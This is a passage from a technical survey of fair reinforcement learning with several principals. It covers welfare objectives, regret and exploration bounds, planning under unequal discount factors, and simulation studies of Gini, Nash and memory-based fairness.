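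Adding 1 inside the logarithm avoids an infinite penalty when a return is zero. Like the plain sum of logarithms, though, this objective can rank policies differently from expected Nash welfare. The guarantee shows that an agent can closely approximate one particular fair objective for a few principals.

### What learning adds

Planning assumes that the agent knows the environment. If it has to learn the transition probabilities by acting, it loses some welfare while it learns. A common measure of this loss is regret, the difference between the welfare of the best policy and that of the agent's policy, added up over K runs. Mandal and Gan bound the regret for the welfare of expected returns in an undiscounted setting where each run lasts H steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

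Their algorithm is optimistic. Before each run, it considers every set of transition probabilities that is consistent with the data so far, and plans for the most favourable one. If the plan works as well as predicted, the agent loses nothing, and if not, the run supplies data that corrects the prediction. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

- H² |S| √(|A|K) for max-min and Gini welfare
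- n Hⁿ⁺¹ |S| √(|A|K) for Nash welfare.

All these bounds grow with the square root of K, so the average loss per run shrinks towards zero as K grows. With H = 10, the factor in front of |S| √(|A|K) is 100 for max-min welfare with any number of principals. For Nash welfare, it is 2,000 for two principals and 5 million for five. Mandal and Gan also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of principals under Nash welfare, since in some environments the regret is at least proportional to n(H/2)ⁿ √(|S||A|K).

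Most of the growth in the Nash welfare bound comes from the units, so it is a weaker argument against Nash welfare than it appears. Mandal and Gan define Nash welfare as the product of the returns, without taking the root, and that product can be as large as Hⁿ. Dividing each bound by the largest possible welfare leaves nH for Nash welfare and H for the other two, or 50 and 10 with five principals and ten steps. In the environments used to prove the lower bound, every principal gets 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, so all the returns are equal. Their geometric mean is then the common return, and the loss in the geometric mean doesn't depend on n.

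The units matter again in Ju, Ghosh and Shroff's *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which measures Nash welfare by the sum of logarithms of expected returns. The main term of its regret bound is n H² |S| √(|A|K)/ε, where ε is a lower limit on every principal's return. Assuming that each reward is at least ε/H guarantees this limit. The bound avoids the exponential growth, but it becomes useless if some principal may get almost nothing, because the logarithm then falls without limit. Ju and colleagues note that their bound is not comparable with Mandal and Gan's.

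Mandal and Gan's method for optimistic planning takes polynomial time for max-min and Nash welfare, but nᴼ⁽ⁿ⁾ time for Gini welfare because it uses one constraint per ordering of the n principals. The reformulation with the sums Sₖ would probably avoid this longer running time.

For max-min welfare, Mandal and Gan also consider a weaker kind of regret, which adds up each principal's returns over all K runs before taking the minimum. An agent that serves A in one run and B in the next does well by this measure, but badly when the minimum is taken within each run. The weaker measure suits principals who take part in every run, and its regret bound is lower by a factor of H. Its algorithm works like a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses weights that emphasise whichever principal is worst off.

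Cousins and colleagues count exploratory steps instead of measuring regret. They argue that one can't judge a single action fair or unfair, since the best policy in the turn-taking model picks A and B equally often. At each step, their learner, E4, must either explore or announce a policy within ε of the best from the current state.

E4 treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it checks whether it has a reasonable chance of reaching an unknown one soon. If so, it heads there; otherwise, it outputs a policy based on what it has learned.

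The number of exploratory steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of principals, because one visit to a state provides a sample of everybody's reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is also proportional to the sixth power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by about 64. E4 learns a model of the environment rather than a particular policy, so the designer can change the welfare function during learning. The guarantee requires a Lipschitz welfare function, which again excludes Nash welfare.

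Letting the principals take turns exploring would be simpler, but it can miss the best policy. Cousins and colleagues add a third action, worth 2/3 to each principal, to the turn-taking model. This action is the best under max-min welfare, but neither principal has a reason to try it often because each has another action worth 1 to itself.

For expected welfare, Peng and colleagues combine their planning algorithm with a similar exploration method. The number of actions taken and the computing time are polynomial in the horizon and the numbers of states and available actions, but exponential in the number of principals.

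| Objective | What the bound limits | Growth with principals and horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min or Gini welfare of expected returns | regret | H² |
| Product of expected returns | regret | n Hⁿ⁺¹ |
| Sum of logarithms of expected returns, each at least ε | regret | n H²/ε |
| Lipschitz welfare of expected returns | exploratory steps | log n and about 1/(1 − γ)⁶ |
| Expected sum of ln(Gᵢ + 1), known environment | computing time | (n²T²/ε)ⁿ |

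### Planning with unequal discount factors

If the discount factors differ, each principal i needs its own occupancy measure dᵢ, because a visit at step t has weight γᵢᵗ for that principal. The measures must all come from the same policy, but constraining each one separately doesn't ensure this. In the sharing model, d₁ could come from a policy that gives every unit to the impatient principal, and d₂ from one that gives every unit to the patient principal. Both normalised returns would then be 1, which no single policy can achieve.

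The agent can instead use a separate set of undiscounted frequencies for each step. If qₜ(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, then

E[Gᵢ] = Σₜ γᵢᵗ Σ qₜ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a)

The returns are again linear in the frequencies, and so are the constraints that link each step to the next. The solution is a counting policy, possibly randomised, so the agent doesn't need running totals to follow it. However, the programme can get large, because it has |S| × |A| variables for every step, and it can only cover a finite number of steps. To leave out less than 1% of a principal's total weight, it needs 44 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 459 for 0.99.

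There is also a way to use the solver for sums directly. It relies on the convexity of the set of achievable expected returns, which still holds when the discount factors differ. If two policies give principal i expected returns of gᵢ and gᵢ′, choosing the first with probability λ at the start gives it

λgᵢ + (1 − λ)gᵢ′

because each principal's discounting takes place inside its own return, before anyone averages over runs.

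Maximising a smooth concave function over a convex set is the task of the Frank–Wolfe method, an algorithm from 1956. It needs only a solver for linear objectives, which here means weighted sums of returns, and the algorithm of Bahmani and colleagues is one. Starting from an achievable list g with positive entries, the method repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the weights wᵢ = ∂W/∂gᵢ, the rate at which welfare rises with each principal's return.
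2. Use the solver to find the policy with the highest weighted sum of returns. Call its list of returns y.
3. Calculate the gap Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − gᵢ), and stop if it is small enough.
4. Replace g with the best mixture of g and y.

The best achievable welfare exceeds W(g) by at most the gap. This holds because W is concave, so no achievable list h has a welfare above W(g) + Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − gᵢ), and y maximises that sum. For a smooth W, the error after k rounds is at most a constant divided by k.

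In the sharing model, two calls to the solver are enough to maximise Nash welfare. The objective is the sum of the logarithms of the normalised returns, so each weight is 1/gᵢ. The search starts from an equal split, with returns of (0.5, 0.5). The weights are then equal, so the solver returns the plan with the highest unweighted sum of returns, which gives the impatient principal three steps and yields (0.875, 0.729). The best mixture puts all its weight on this plan, so the new weights are 1.14 and 1.37. The solver returns the same plan again, so the gap is zero, which proves that the three-step plan is optimal even among randomised policies.

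The method can get stuck under max-min welfare because that objective is not smooth. At returns of (0.875, 0.729), all the weight falls on the patient principal, so the solver picks the plan that is best for that principal, with returns of (0, 1). The best mixture of this plan with the current one brings both returns to 0.764. From there, shifting towards either principal's favourite plan lowers the other's return, so the method stops short of the true maximum of 0.786.

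For max-min welfare, the agent can search over weights. Each set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 has a best achievable weighted sum of returns, and the lowest of these sums equals the highest achievable minimum return. In the sharing model, the lowest sum is 0.786, at weights of 0.393 for the impatient principal and 0.607 for the patient one. At these weights, giving the unit at step 2 to either principal yields the same weighted sum. The same approach works for Gini welfare, with a narrower range of weights.

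### Learning with unequal discount factors

Some of the learning results carry over with little change. Ju and colleagues' model allows rewards to depend on the step, so one can multiply each principal's rewards by its discount weight γᵢᵗ and cut the run off after H steps. Their bound for max-min welfare then applies unchanged. Their bound for the sum of logarithms assumes a minimum reward at every step. Heavily discounted rewards would fall below that minimum, but the proof uses the assumption mainly to keep the returns away from zero. E4's exploration should also carry over, because transition probabilities and rewards don't depend on the principals' discount factors. The agent would have to plan for the longest horizon among the principals and announce counting policies instead of stationary ones.

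Welfare Q-learning needs a separate discount clock for each principal. When it chooses an action, the agent must apply W to the list with entries

Rᵢ + γᵢᶜ Qᵢ(s, a)

The table update for principal i uses γᵢ in place of γ, and the running total grows by γᵢᶜ rᵢ. A single step count c is enough to calculate every principal's discount weight, γᵢᶜ. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, using the patient principal's weight for both would overstate the impatient principal's future rewards 357-fold at step 10.

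The clocks correct the choice of action but not the table, which has only one entry for each state and action. In the sharing model, which has a single state, the best Nash plan gives the impatient principal two more units after step 0 but none after step 10, so no single estimate of what that principal will still receive can be right at both times. The table would also have to include the step count, and the next action a* should depend on the running totals.

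To adapt the equation of Peng and colleagues to principals with different discount factors, one replaces R + γᵀ⁻ᵗ r(s, a) with a list in which each principal's reward has its own factor γᵢᵀ⁻ᵗ. The number of grid points stays the same for a given horizon and grid, and the computing time is still exponential in the number of principals. The hardness proof also still holds, because one can divide each reward by its recipient's own discount weight.

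## Simulations that optimise welfare of whole returns

The guarantees for planning and learning cover environments with a manageable number of states. A traffic junction has far too many, because its state includes the waiting time in every lane. For such problems, researchers train agents in simulation and measure each principal's return. The results indicate whether a fair objective leads to more equal returns in practice, and sometimes how much it reduces total return.

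### Deep agents trained on Gini welfare

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues trained two versions of each of three standard algorithms, one to optimise the average over principals and one to optimise Gini welfare. One algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. The other two, A2C and PPO, are policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the estimated return.

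For Gini welfare, a policy-gradient agent estimates every principal's return from the start of a run, sorts the estimates, and multiplies each principal's gradient by the weight for its rank. With two principals and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a gain for the worse-off principal counts twice as much as an equal gain for the other. The weights swap if the order of the two estimates reverses.

The experiments used three environments:

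- Species conservation. The principals are sea otters and the abalone they eat. The agent can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against abalone poachers, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. Each species' reward is its scaled population density, and a run lasts 3,650 steps, or ten years.
- Traffic lights. The principals are the four directions at a junction, and each one's reward is its negated waiting time.
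- A data centre. The principals are 16 computers that share a network. Each one's reward is its bandwidth, reduced when queues build up.

All principals had a discount factor of 0.99, and each Gini weight was half the one before. Siddique and colleagues averaged their results over 50 training runs for the first two environments and 20 for the third. They scored each trained policy by averaging each principal's rewards over test runs and applying the Gini function to those averages, so this score measures the welfare of expected returns.

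The Gini versions had higher Gini scores than the originals in all three environments, and the originals did better on the average over principals. The paper shows these results in graphs, without exact figures, but the species scores still reveal something about the trade-off. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3,

Gini welfare = (total return + return of the worse-off principal) / 3

so a policy with a lower total can score higher only if the worse-off principal gains more than the total loses. The Gini agents met this condition. In a second test, the weights were 10/11 and 1/11, which makes Gini welfare equal to (total + 9 × worse-off) / 11. A higher score is then compatible with a loss in total return of up to nine times the worse-off species' gain.

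These comparisons depend on how one scales the densities of otters and abalone, since Gini welfare is not scale-invariant. The data centre avoids this problem because every principal's reward is in the same unit. However, the halving rule, which is moderate for two principals, is close to max-min welfare for the data centre's 16. The worst-off gets half of the total weight, and the eight best-off share 0.4% of it. As long as the principals' order stays the same, the agent would take up to 32,768 units of bandwidth from the best-off computer to give one unit to the worst-off.

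At the traffic junction, the Gini version of PPO had the highest Gini score. The Gini version of DQN did less well, although it beat a fixed schedule of lights. Siddique and colleagues suggest that DQN does worse because it can't learn to randomise. When they let the traffic change over the day, the Gini version of PPO again had a much higher Gini score than the original PPO, but a worse average waiting time.

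### From discounted to average reward

A junction operates indefinitely, so the quantity of interest may be the average reward per step in the long run. Training with discounting is easier, and Siddique and colleagues prove a bound on what it costs. Compare the Gini welfare of long-run average rewards under two policies, the best one for average rewards and the best one for discounted returns. The second falls short by at most

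R(1 − γ) × [ρ(σ₁) + ρ(σ₂)], where ρ(σ) = σ / (γ − (1 − γ)σ)

Here R is an upper bound on the size of the rewards, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how long each policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both 10, the loss is at most 0.22R at γ = 0.99 and 0.0002R at γ = 0.99999.

Siddique and colleagues conclude that the loss tends to zero as γ approaches 1. This doesn't follow, because the best discounted policy changes with γ and may take longer and longer to settle. Suppose a van starts in district A, where every step yields rewards of (1, 0), and can move to district B, where every step yields (0, 1). If γ = 0.99 and the van leaves A with probability 1/99 at each step, then stays in B forever, both normalised returns are exactly 0.5. No policy has higher Gini welfare, since the two returns always add to 1.

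In the long run, however, this van is always in B. Its average rewards are (0, 1), which give a Gini welfare of 1/3 under weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Moving back and forth would give average rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and a welfare of 1/2. At a higher discount factor, the van stays in A longer before it leaves, but the gap in long-run welfare is the same. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires γ to exceed σ/(σ + 1), because the two are equal here. Other policies tie with the one-way trip on discounted returns, but a small penalty for moving between districts would break the tie in favour of the one-way trip.

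The experiments show no sign of this problem. When Siddique and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 at the traffic junction, PPO's Gini scores hardly changed. Cars keep arriving from every direction, so a policy that abandons one direction soon does worse.

### Welfare Q-learning against simpler methods

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning, which chooses actions by the Nash welfare of past and estimated future rewards combined. In their first environment, a taxi can carry one passenger at a time. The principals are routes, and each route receives a reward of 30 when the taxi completes a trip on it. If the taxi tries to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place, every principal receives a reward of −10. In the second environment, the agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random on a five-by-five grid, and each type of resource is a principal.

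There were three baselines:

1. A weighted sum of the principals' returns, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare in a search.
2. A stationary policy that uses the table from Welfare Q-learning but ignores past rewards.
3. A mixture that follows the best policy for one principal for a fixed number of steps, then the best policy for the next.

Each episode lasted 10,000 steps. Fan and colleagues calculated the welfare of each run and averaged it over 50 runs, so they measured expected welfare.

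Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both environments. In the taxi environment, the weighted sum had the highest total return but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Welfare Q-learning had the second-highest total return and regularly served the worst-off route, which got no service under the weighted sum. The paper again gives no exact figures, so the size of the gap in total return is unknown.

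The stationary policy did worse than Welfare Q-learning on both measures. To serve every route, a stationary taxi has to drive a long loop, whereas an agent that remembers past rewards can serve one route several times before moving on. Memory made the service both fairer and more efficient, so some of the efficiency that seems to be lost to fairness may be lost because the policy is stationary.

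The mixture came close to Welfare Q-learning in the taxi environment, where taking turns suits the task, but achieved lower Nash welfare in the resource-collection environment. There it passed nearby items of one type while collecting another. Its results also don't reflect the search that Fan and colleagues had to run to find the best switching interval, which was 227 steps for the taxi.

All principals had the same discount factor. The paper doesn't state its value, but that interval gives a clue. With a factor of 0.99, only 10% of the weight remains after 227 steps and 1% after 454, so the third route in line would receive almost no discounted return. The mixture's good score suggests that the factor was much closer to 1 or that the scores were not discounted.

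Welfare Q-learning also doesn't exactly optimise its objective when the environment is random. Its table stores average future returns, so the agent averages over future random outcomes before applying the welfare function. With an accurate table, it would choose the earlier gamble between totals of (0, 8) and (8, 1) over a safe (4, 4), just like an agent that maximises the welfare of expected returns. This weakness probably doesn't show in the resource environment, because many small random events average out over 10,000 steps.

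### The test with rescaled rewards

When every resource was worth 10, the Nash agent collected similar amounts of all three types, while the weighted-sum agent neglected swords. Fan and colleagues then raised the value of a sword to 50. The weighted-sum agent switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, but the Nash agent collected the three types in roughly the same proportions as before.

This agrees with the scale invariance of Nash welfare. The invariance is only approximate in the experiment because the agent maximises the sum of ln(Rᵢ + λ), where λ is a small number added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

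The comparison is a little unfair to the weighted sum, because a designer who knows that the value of swords has risen fivefold can divide the weight on swords by five and recover the old policy exactly. With Nash welfare, the designer doesn't need to know about the change. But the weighted-sum policy already neglected swords in the original units, so adjusting the weights only restores that neglect.

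The test can't show how a Nash agent treats principals who differ in patience. Rescaling multiplies the sword's value by the same factor of five at every step, so it can't reproduce the effect of changing a principal's discount factor, which alters the value of late rewards relative to early ones.

### Learning a set of fair policies

Both earlier studies train one policy for one welfare function, so a designer who changes the weights must retrain. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train a single network that takes the weights as an extra input. They start from Envelope, an existing method that learns the best policy for every weighted sum, and replace the sum with Gini welfare. A second version adds a running total of past rewards to the state, and a third also randomises its actions.

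They tested the three versions on species conservation, on a grid with gold, gems and less valuable stones, and on an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. In the shop, a product earns 1 when a customer buys it after seeing its advertisement. All principals had a discount factor of 0.99, and the results are averages over five training runs. The baselines were Envelope, GPI-LS and PCN, which learn sets of policies without a fairness objective.

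All three fair versions had higher Gini welfare than the baselines in every environment. The fairness scores appear only in graphs, but the paper gives numbers for hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of possible returns a set of policies covers. The table shows average hypervolumes, in units of 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁹ from left to right.

| Method | Species | Resources | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
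| PCN | 1.81 | 11.69 | 10.17 |
| GPI-LS | 2.82 | 7.33 | 10.44 |
| Envelope | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini, no memory | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini with running total | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini with running total and randomisation | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Replacing the weighted sum with Gini welfare lowers the hypervolume slightly in each case, but adding memory and randomisation raises it by more than that loss. The version with both additions improves on Envelope by more than the reported variation between runs in the species and resource environments, but in advertising the gain is only 0.07, with a reported spread of about 2.

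Hypervolume is a poor guide to fairness. Measured from zero, the policies (9, 1) and (1, 9) together cover an area of 17, and (4, 4) covers 16, but (4, 4) has a higher Gini welfare than either of them with weights 2/3 and 1/3 (4 against 3.67). The paper's other measure, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the principals' returns divided by their mean. It favours equal returns even when they are very low. In the resource environment, PCN and GPI-LS had low variation but collected little, while the randomised Gini version had more variation and the highest welfare.

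With a common discount factor, some stationary policy always maximises the welfare of expected returns, so memory can't raise the best achievable score. But that policy may have to randomise, which the first version doesn't do. An agent that can't randomise can instead use a running total to alternate between two principals, which is probably why the second version does better than the first.

The role of randomisation is less clear. As printed, the third version's learning rule multiplies each action's estimated returns by the action's probability, applies the Gini function to each product and adds the results. Gini welfare scales in proportion to returns, so this sum is the probability-weighted average of the actions' welfare. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore scores 1/3, the same as always choosing (1, 0), although its expected returns of (1/2, 1/2) have a welfare of 1/2.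 The third version did score highest, but its learning rule doesn't reward the balance that randomisation creates. Better exploration may explain part of the gain.

Gini welfare assigns weights by rank, with the largest on the worst-off, so a designer cannot use them to favour a particular principal. Siddique, Li and Cao tested new preferences with the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) for the two species. Once sorted, the first and last pairs give the same welfare function, and the middle pair is utilitarian. With two principals, the policies can therefore only range from utilitarian to max-min welfare.

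### How many policies cover every power mean?

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) use power means to cover a similar range, from max-min welfare through Nash to utilitarian welfare. They look for a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every value of the exponent p.

Their method uses the fact that a power mean never falls as p rises. The designer picks a target such as α = 0.9, meaning that some policy in the portfolio must reach at least 90% of the best possible welfare at every p. The algorithm then works upwards:

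1. Start at p = −ln n / ln(1/α), which is about −13 for four principals and α = 0.9. Below this value, the power mean exceeds the worst-off principal's return by a factor of at most 1/α, so one policy is enough for everything down to max-min welfare.
2. Find the best policy at the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search for a higher p up to which this policy still meets the target. The search can skip the values in between, because if the policy's welfare at the lower end of an interval is at least α times the best welfare at the upper end, it meets the target throughout.
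4. Repeat from step 2 until p reaches 1.

If the largest reward is κ times the smallest, the number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α). For κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the proven upper bound is about 90 policies, far more than the experiments needed.

The first environment simulates a taxi with four routes. Kim and colleagues trained policies for it with Welfare Q-learning and a common discount factor of 0.99. In the second environment, an agency distributes aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third is based on a real programme in which the Indian organisation ARMMAN sends health messages to mothers. Health workers can call only a few of the mothers each week. The principals are social groups that differ in characteristics such as age and education.

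A portfolio's score is its worst result over a grid of values of p, as a fraction of the best welfare that any trained policy achieves. The table compares the method with two baselines, random values of p and random policies, each averaged over ten draws.

| Environment | Policies | Portfolio method | Random p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
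| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A few policies are enough in all three environments. The taxi's score falls from 0.97 with three policies to 0.87 with eight, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. The guarantee assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each p, which Welfare Q-learning doesn't ensure. The guarantee also requires strictly positive rewards, but the taxi gets 0 for driving and can lose 10 for a mistake.

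The method takes a lot of computation, because each search step requires another optimal policy. For ten taxi policies, it solved 144 optimisation problems. A variant that repeatedly picks a new p in the interval that seems worst covered solved only ten and reached 0.92.

The scores for single policies are also the best available measure of the return lost by choosing a fair policy. Each score limits both the loss in total return and the loss to the worst-off principal, because it covers both ends of the range of welfare functions. With the variant that needs less computation, one health policy scores 0.938, so its total return and its return for the worst-off group are each at most 6.2% below the highest among the trained policies. The limit is 11.5% for disaster aid and 34% in the taxi environment, where the choice of welfare function therefore matters much more.

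### Discount factors and scores in the four studies

None of the four studies gives its principals different discount factors.

| Study | Principals | Discount factor | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique and colleagues, 2020 | 2 species, 4 directions, 16 computers | 0.99 for all; 0.99999 for all in one check | welfare of expected returns |
| Fan and colleagues | taxi routes, 3 resources | the same for all, value not stated | expected welfare |
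| Siddique, Li and Cao | 2 species, 3 resources, 7 products | 0.99 for all | Gini welfare, order of averaging unclear |
| Kim and colleagues, taxi | 4 routes | 0.99 for all in training | expected welfare |
| Kim and colleagues, aid and health | 12 groups of neighbourhoods, social groups | none; returns are plain sums | welfare of expected returns |

The last column matters when comparing results because a policy can have a high welfare of expected returns even if its Nash welfare is zero in every run, as in the winner-takes-all coin toss. A paper's training objective doesn't determine which kind of score it reports, as with the August 2026 method for steering a trained agent.

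Every experiment uses a common discount factor, so none can show which principal a welfare function favours when their patience differs. This includes the check with 0.99999, which raised the discount factor for all four directions together. The long-run average reward ignores any finite delay, so differences in patience don't affect it. Under that criterion, the impatient principal in the sharing model gets nothing from the three-step plan.

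A common factor can also hide large differences between plans. Suppose the two principals in the sharing model have factors of 0.5 and 0.9, but the agent uses 0.9 for both and alternates between them. With that factor, whoever goes first gets 0.526 and the other gets 0.474, so going first seems to raise a principal's return by only about 11%. But going first doubles the impatient principal's return by its own factor, from 0.333 to 0.667.

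The taxi environment would be convenient for testing this because it already records each route's rewards separately. Experimenters could give two routes discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, each with its own discount clock, and report both normalised returns under each welfare function.

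## Simulations that judge fairness from a running total

Welfare Q-learning keeps a running total for each principal, but it is designed to achieve high welfare over the whole run. A designer can also apply the welfare function to the running totals after every step. This is a compromise between judging whole returns, which can hide a long bad stretch, and judging single steps, which doesn't distinguish turn-taking from permanent exclusion.

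Suppose the agent hands out four goods, each worth 1, to principals A and B without discounting. In the order A, B, A, B, the running totals are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2), with Nash welfare of 0, 1, 1.41 and 2. In the order A, A, B, B, the Nash welfare is 0, 0, 1.41 and 2. Both orders end at (2, 2), and in both, the Nash welfare of each step's rewards alone is 0. Summing the Nash welfare of the running totals distinguishes the two orders. The sum is 4.41 for the first, 3.41 for the second, and 0 if A receives everything.

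### Fairness at the end, at every moment and at intervals

Alamdari, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, begin with the distribution of vaccines to many countries. Logistics may favour large batches, one country after another. The result is fair once the last batch arrives, but some countries wait much longer than others. The paper therefore uses a fairness function F, which depends on everything that has happened up to step t. With F scaled to lie between 0 (unfair) and 1 (fair), a policy can be fair in several senses:

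- Fair in the limit: F approaches 1 as the run continues.
- Fair at any time: F is at least 1 − ε at every step of a given interval, for a chosen tolerance ε.
- Periodically fair: any k consecutive steps include at least one at which F equals 1.

A related notion, bounded fairness, judges the process over a limited period or at chosen points, such as after every million vaccines.

For two principals, let F be the smaller total divided by the larger. Strict turn-taking is periodically fair with k = 2, because the totals are equal after every second good. It is also fair in the limit, because F is 0 after the first good, 1/2 after the third and 2/3 after the fifth, and continues to approach 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, it is fair at any time only from the 18th good onwards.

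Fairness in the limit is a weak guarantee. If A gets the first 50 goods, B gets the next 50 and they alternate afterwards, F still approaches 1. But if B's discount factor is 0.9, everything from the 51st good onwards is worth only 0.5% of B's maximum return. Alamdari and colleagues note that a promise of eventual fairness may satisfy only very patient people.

They also propose a function that measures the share of time the worst-treated principal spends in first place, counting ties. It cannot be computed from final totals alone. When A and B alternate and A starts, B is never ahead and ties half the time, so the function tends to 1/2. Repeating the order A, B, B, A instead puts each principal in first place 3/4 of the time, which raises the function to 3/4.

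### Why the past belongs in the state

In the simplest doughnut shop, the agent gives a doughnut to one of two customers at every step. As with the household's dessert, the agent needs a record of who has received what. Redefining the states can't provide a complete record if their number stays finite, because the gap between the customers' totals can grow without limit, while a function of the current state, the action and the next state can take only finitely many values.

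Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state, with a fixed rule for updating it after each action, and prove when a finite memory is enough. The quantities that the agent tracks must take finitely many values, and a finite-state machine must be able to compute their current values from the history. Totals meet these conditions over 100 steps but not over an endless run. Even over 100 steps, with five customers and up to 100 doughnuts, there are about 97 million possible lists of totals.

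An agent that had to visit every combination of totals would learn very slowly. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, uses the designer's knowledge of how the memory works. For example, if the totals are (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the agent gives a doughnut to the second customer, it can also calculate what the reward would have been if the totals had been (4, 3, 4, 3, 3), and it learns from both cases. In a table-based version, the estimates converge to the optimal ones under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

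### Doughnuts and loans

In the main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step is the sum of ln(total + 1) over the customers, where total is the number of doughnuts a customer has received so far, or zero if the agent wasted the doughnut. The agent discounts these rewards with a factor of 0.95 per step. Alamdari and colleagues compared FairQCM with deep Q-networks that stored the same totals, stored only each customer's lead over the worst-off, or reset the totals whenever they were equal. They also compared it with a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember. Over 1,000 episodes and ten training runs, FairQCM reached the highest welfare score.

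The score is a weak measure of fairness because it depends heavily on waste. Near the end of an episode, the reward is 15.22 if each customer has 20 doughnuts and 15.15 if one has 28 and the others have 18 each, but it is 0 if the doughnut at that step is wasted. An agent can therefore outscore others mainly by detecting who is at the counter. FairQCM also trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the networks that stored totals, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

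The second experiment simulates a bank with four loan applicants, two in each of two groups. Members of one group start with a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and members of the other start with 90%. Repaying raises an applicant's chance by 10 percentage points and defaulting lowers it by 10, but it always stays between 20% and 90%. Each applicant applies with probability 0.9 at each of 40 steps. The reward is minus the difference between the groups' running totals of loans, with large penalties for lending to someone who didn't apply or for missing a profit margin of 10%.

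FairQCM again had the best fairness score, and every method reached the profit target. This fairness score measures equality between the groups more directly than the doughnut score does, but it counts loans rather than benefits. The first loan to an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is as likely to damage that applicant's credit as to improve it.

### Rewarding the increase in welfare

The designer can instead reward the agent for the increase in welfare at each step, as the August 2026 method for steering a trained agent does. *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework* (Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) does this for a supplier who divides a limited stock among customers with random demands. The reward at each step is the sum of the increases in the logarithms of the customers' running totals, counting only customers with a current demand.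 Over all steps, these rewards add up to the sum of the logarithms of the final totals, so the order in which customers receive their goods affects the total reward only through those final totals.

One of their experiments, with ten customers and ten steps, compares a learned policy with a planning rule called SAFFE-D. The rule estimates what each customer will still request, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and raises the lowest totals first. With two requests per customer on average, the learned policy scored 35.11 and the rule 35.01. The best possible score, if all requests were known in advance, was 35.74. Each score is a sum of ten logarithms, so the learned policy's geometric mean is about 6% below the optimum and the rule's is about 7% below. With four requests per customer, the rule did slightly better than the learned policy, scoring 47.12 against 47.00, and the optimum was 47.37.

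The learned policy had no information about the distribution of demands, while the rule had its means and standard deviations. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn fair allocation from running totals over ten steps. It doesn't show that the same is true over thousands of steps, because the totals keep growing.

### A memory that fades

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the agent gradually discount past rewards. If u(t) is a principal's reward at step t, its memory is

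Z(t) = g Z(t − 1) + u(t)

where g is a memory factor between 0 and 1. At g = 0 the agent judges only the current step, and at g = 1 it keeps the full total, which the paper calls perfect recall. The proposal draws on psychological research in which people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. For a principal who receives 1, 0, 0 and 1, the memory develops as follows.

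| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory, g = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory, g = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.729 |
| Memory, g = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One of the paper's examples shows why g = 0 is too low. Alice and Bob divide a cake and a doughnut at every step. The doughnut is worth 0.5 to each, while the cake is worth 0.2 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. Step-by-step max-min welfare always gives Alice the doughnut, because the worse-off person then gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Her total therefore pulls ahead of Bob's by 0.2 per step. An agent that equalises the totals gives her the doughnut three times out of five, and both average 0.38 per step.

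Another example is meant to show why g = 1 can be too high. Alice is alone for ten steps, and Bob joins at step 11. Suppose there is one indivisible good per step, worth 1 to either of them, and Alice received the first ten. Under both Nash and max-min welfare, an agent that looks one step ahead gives the next good to whoever has the lower memory.

- At g = 0, the two are tied at every step, so Alice's ten goods have no influence.
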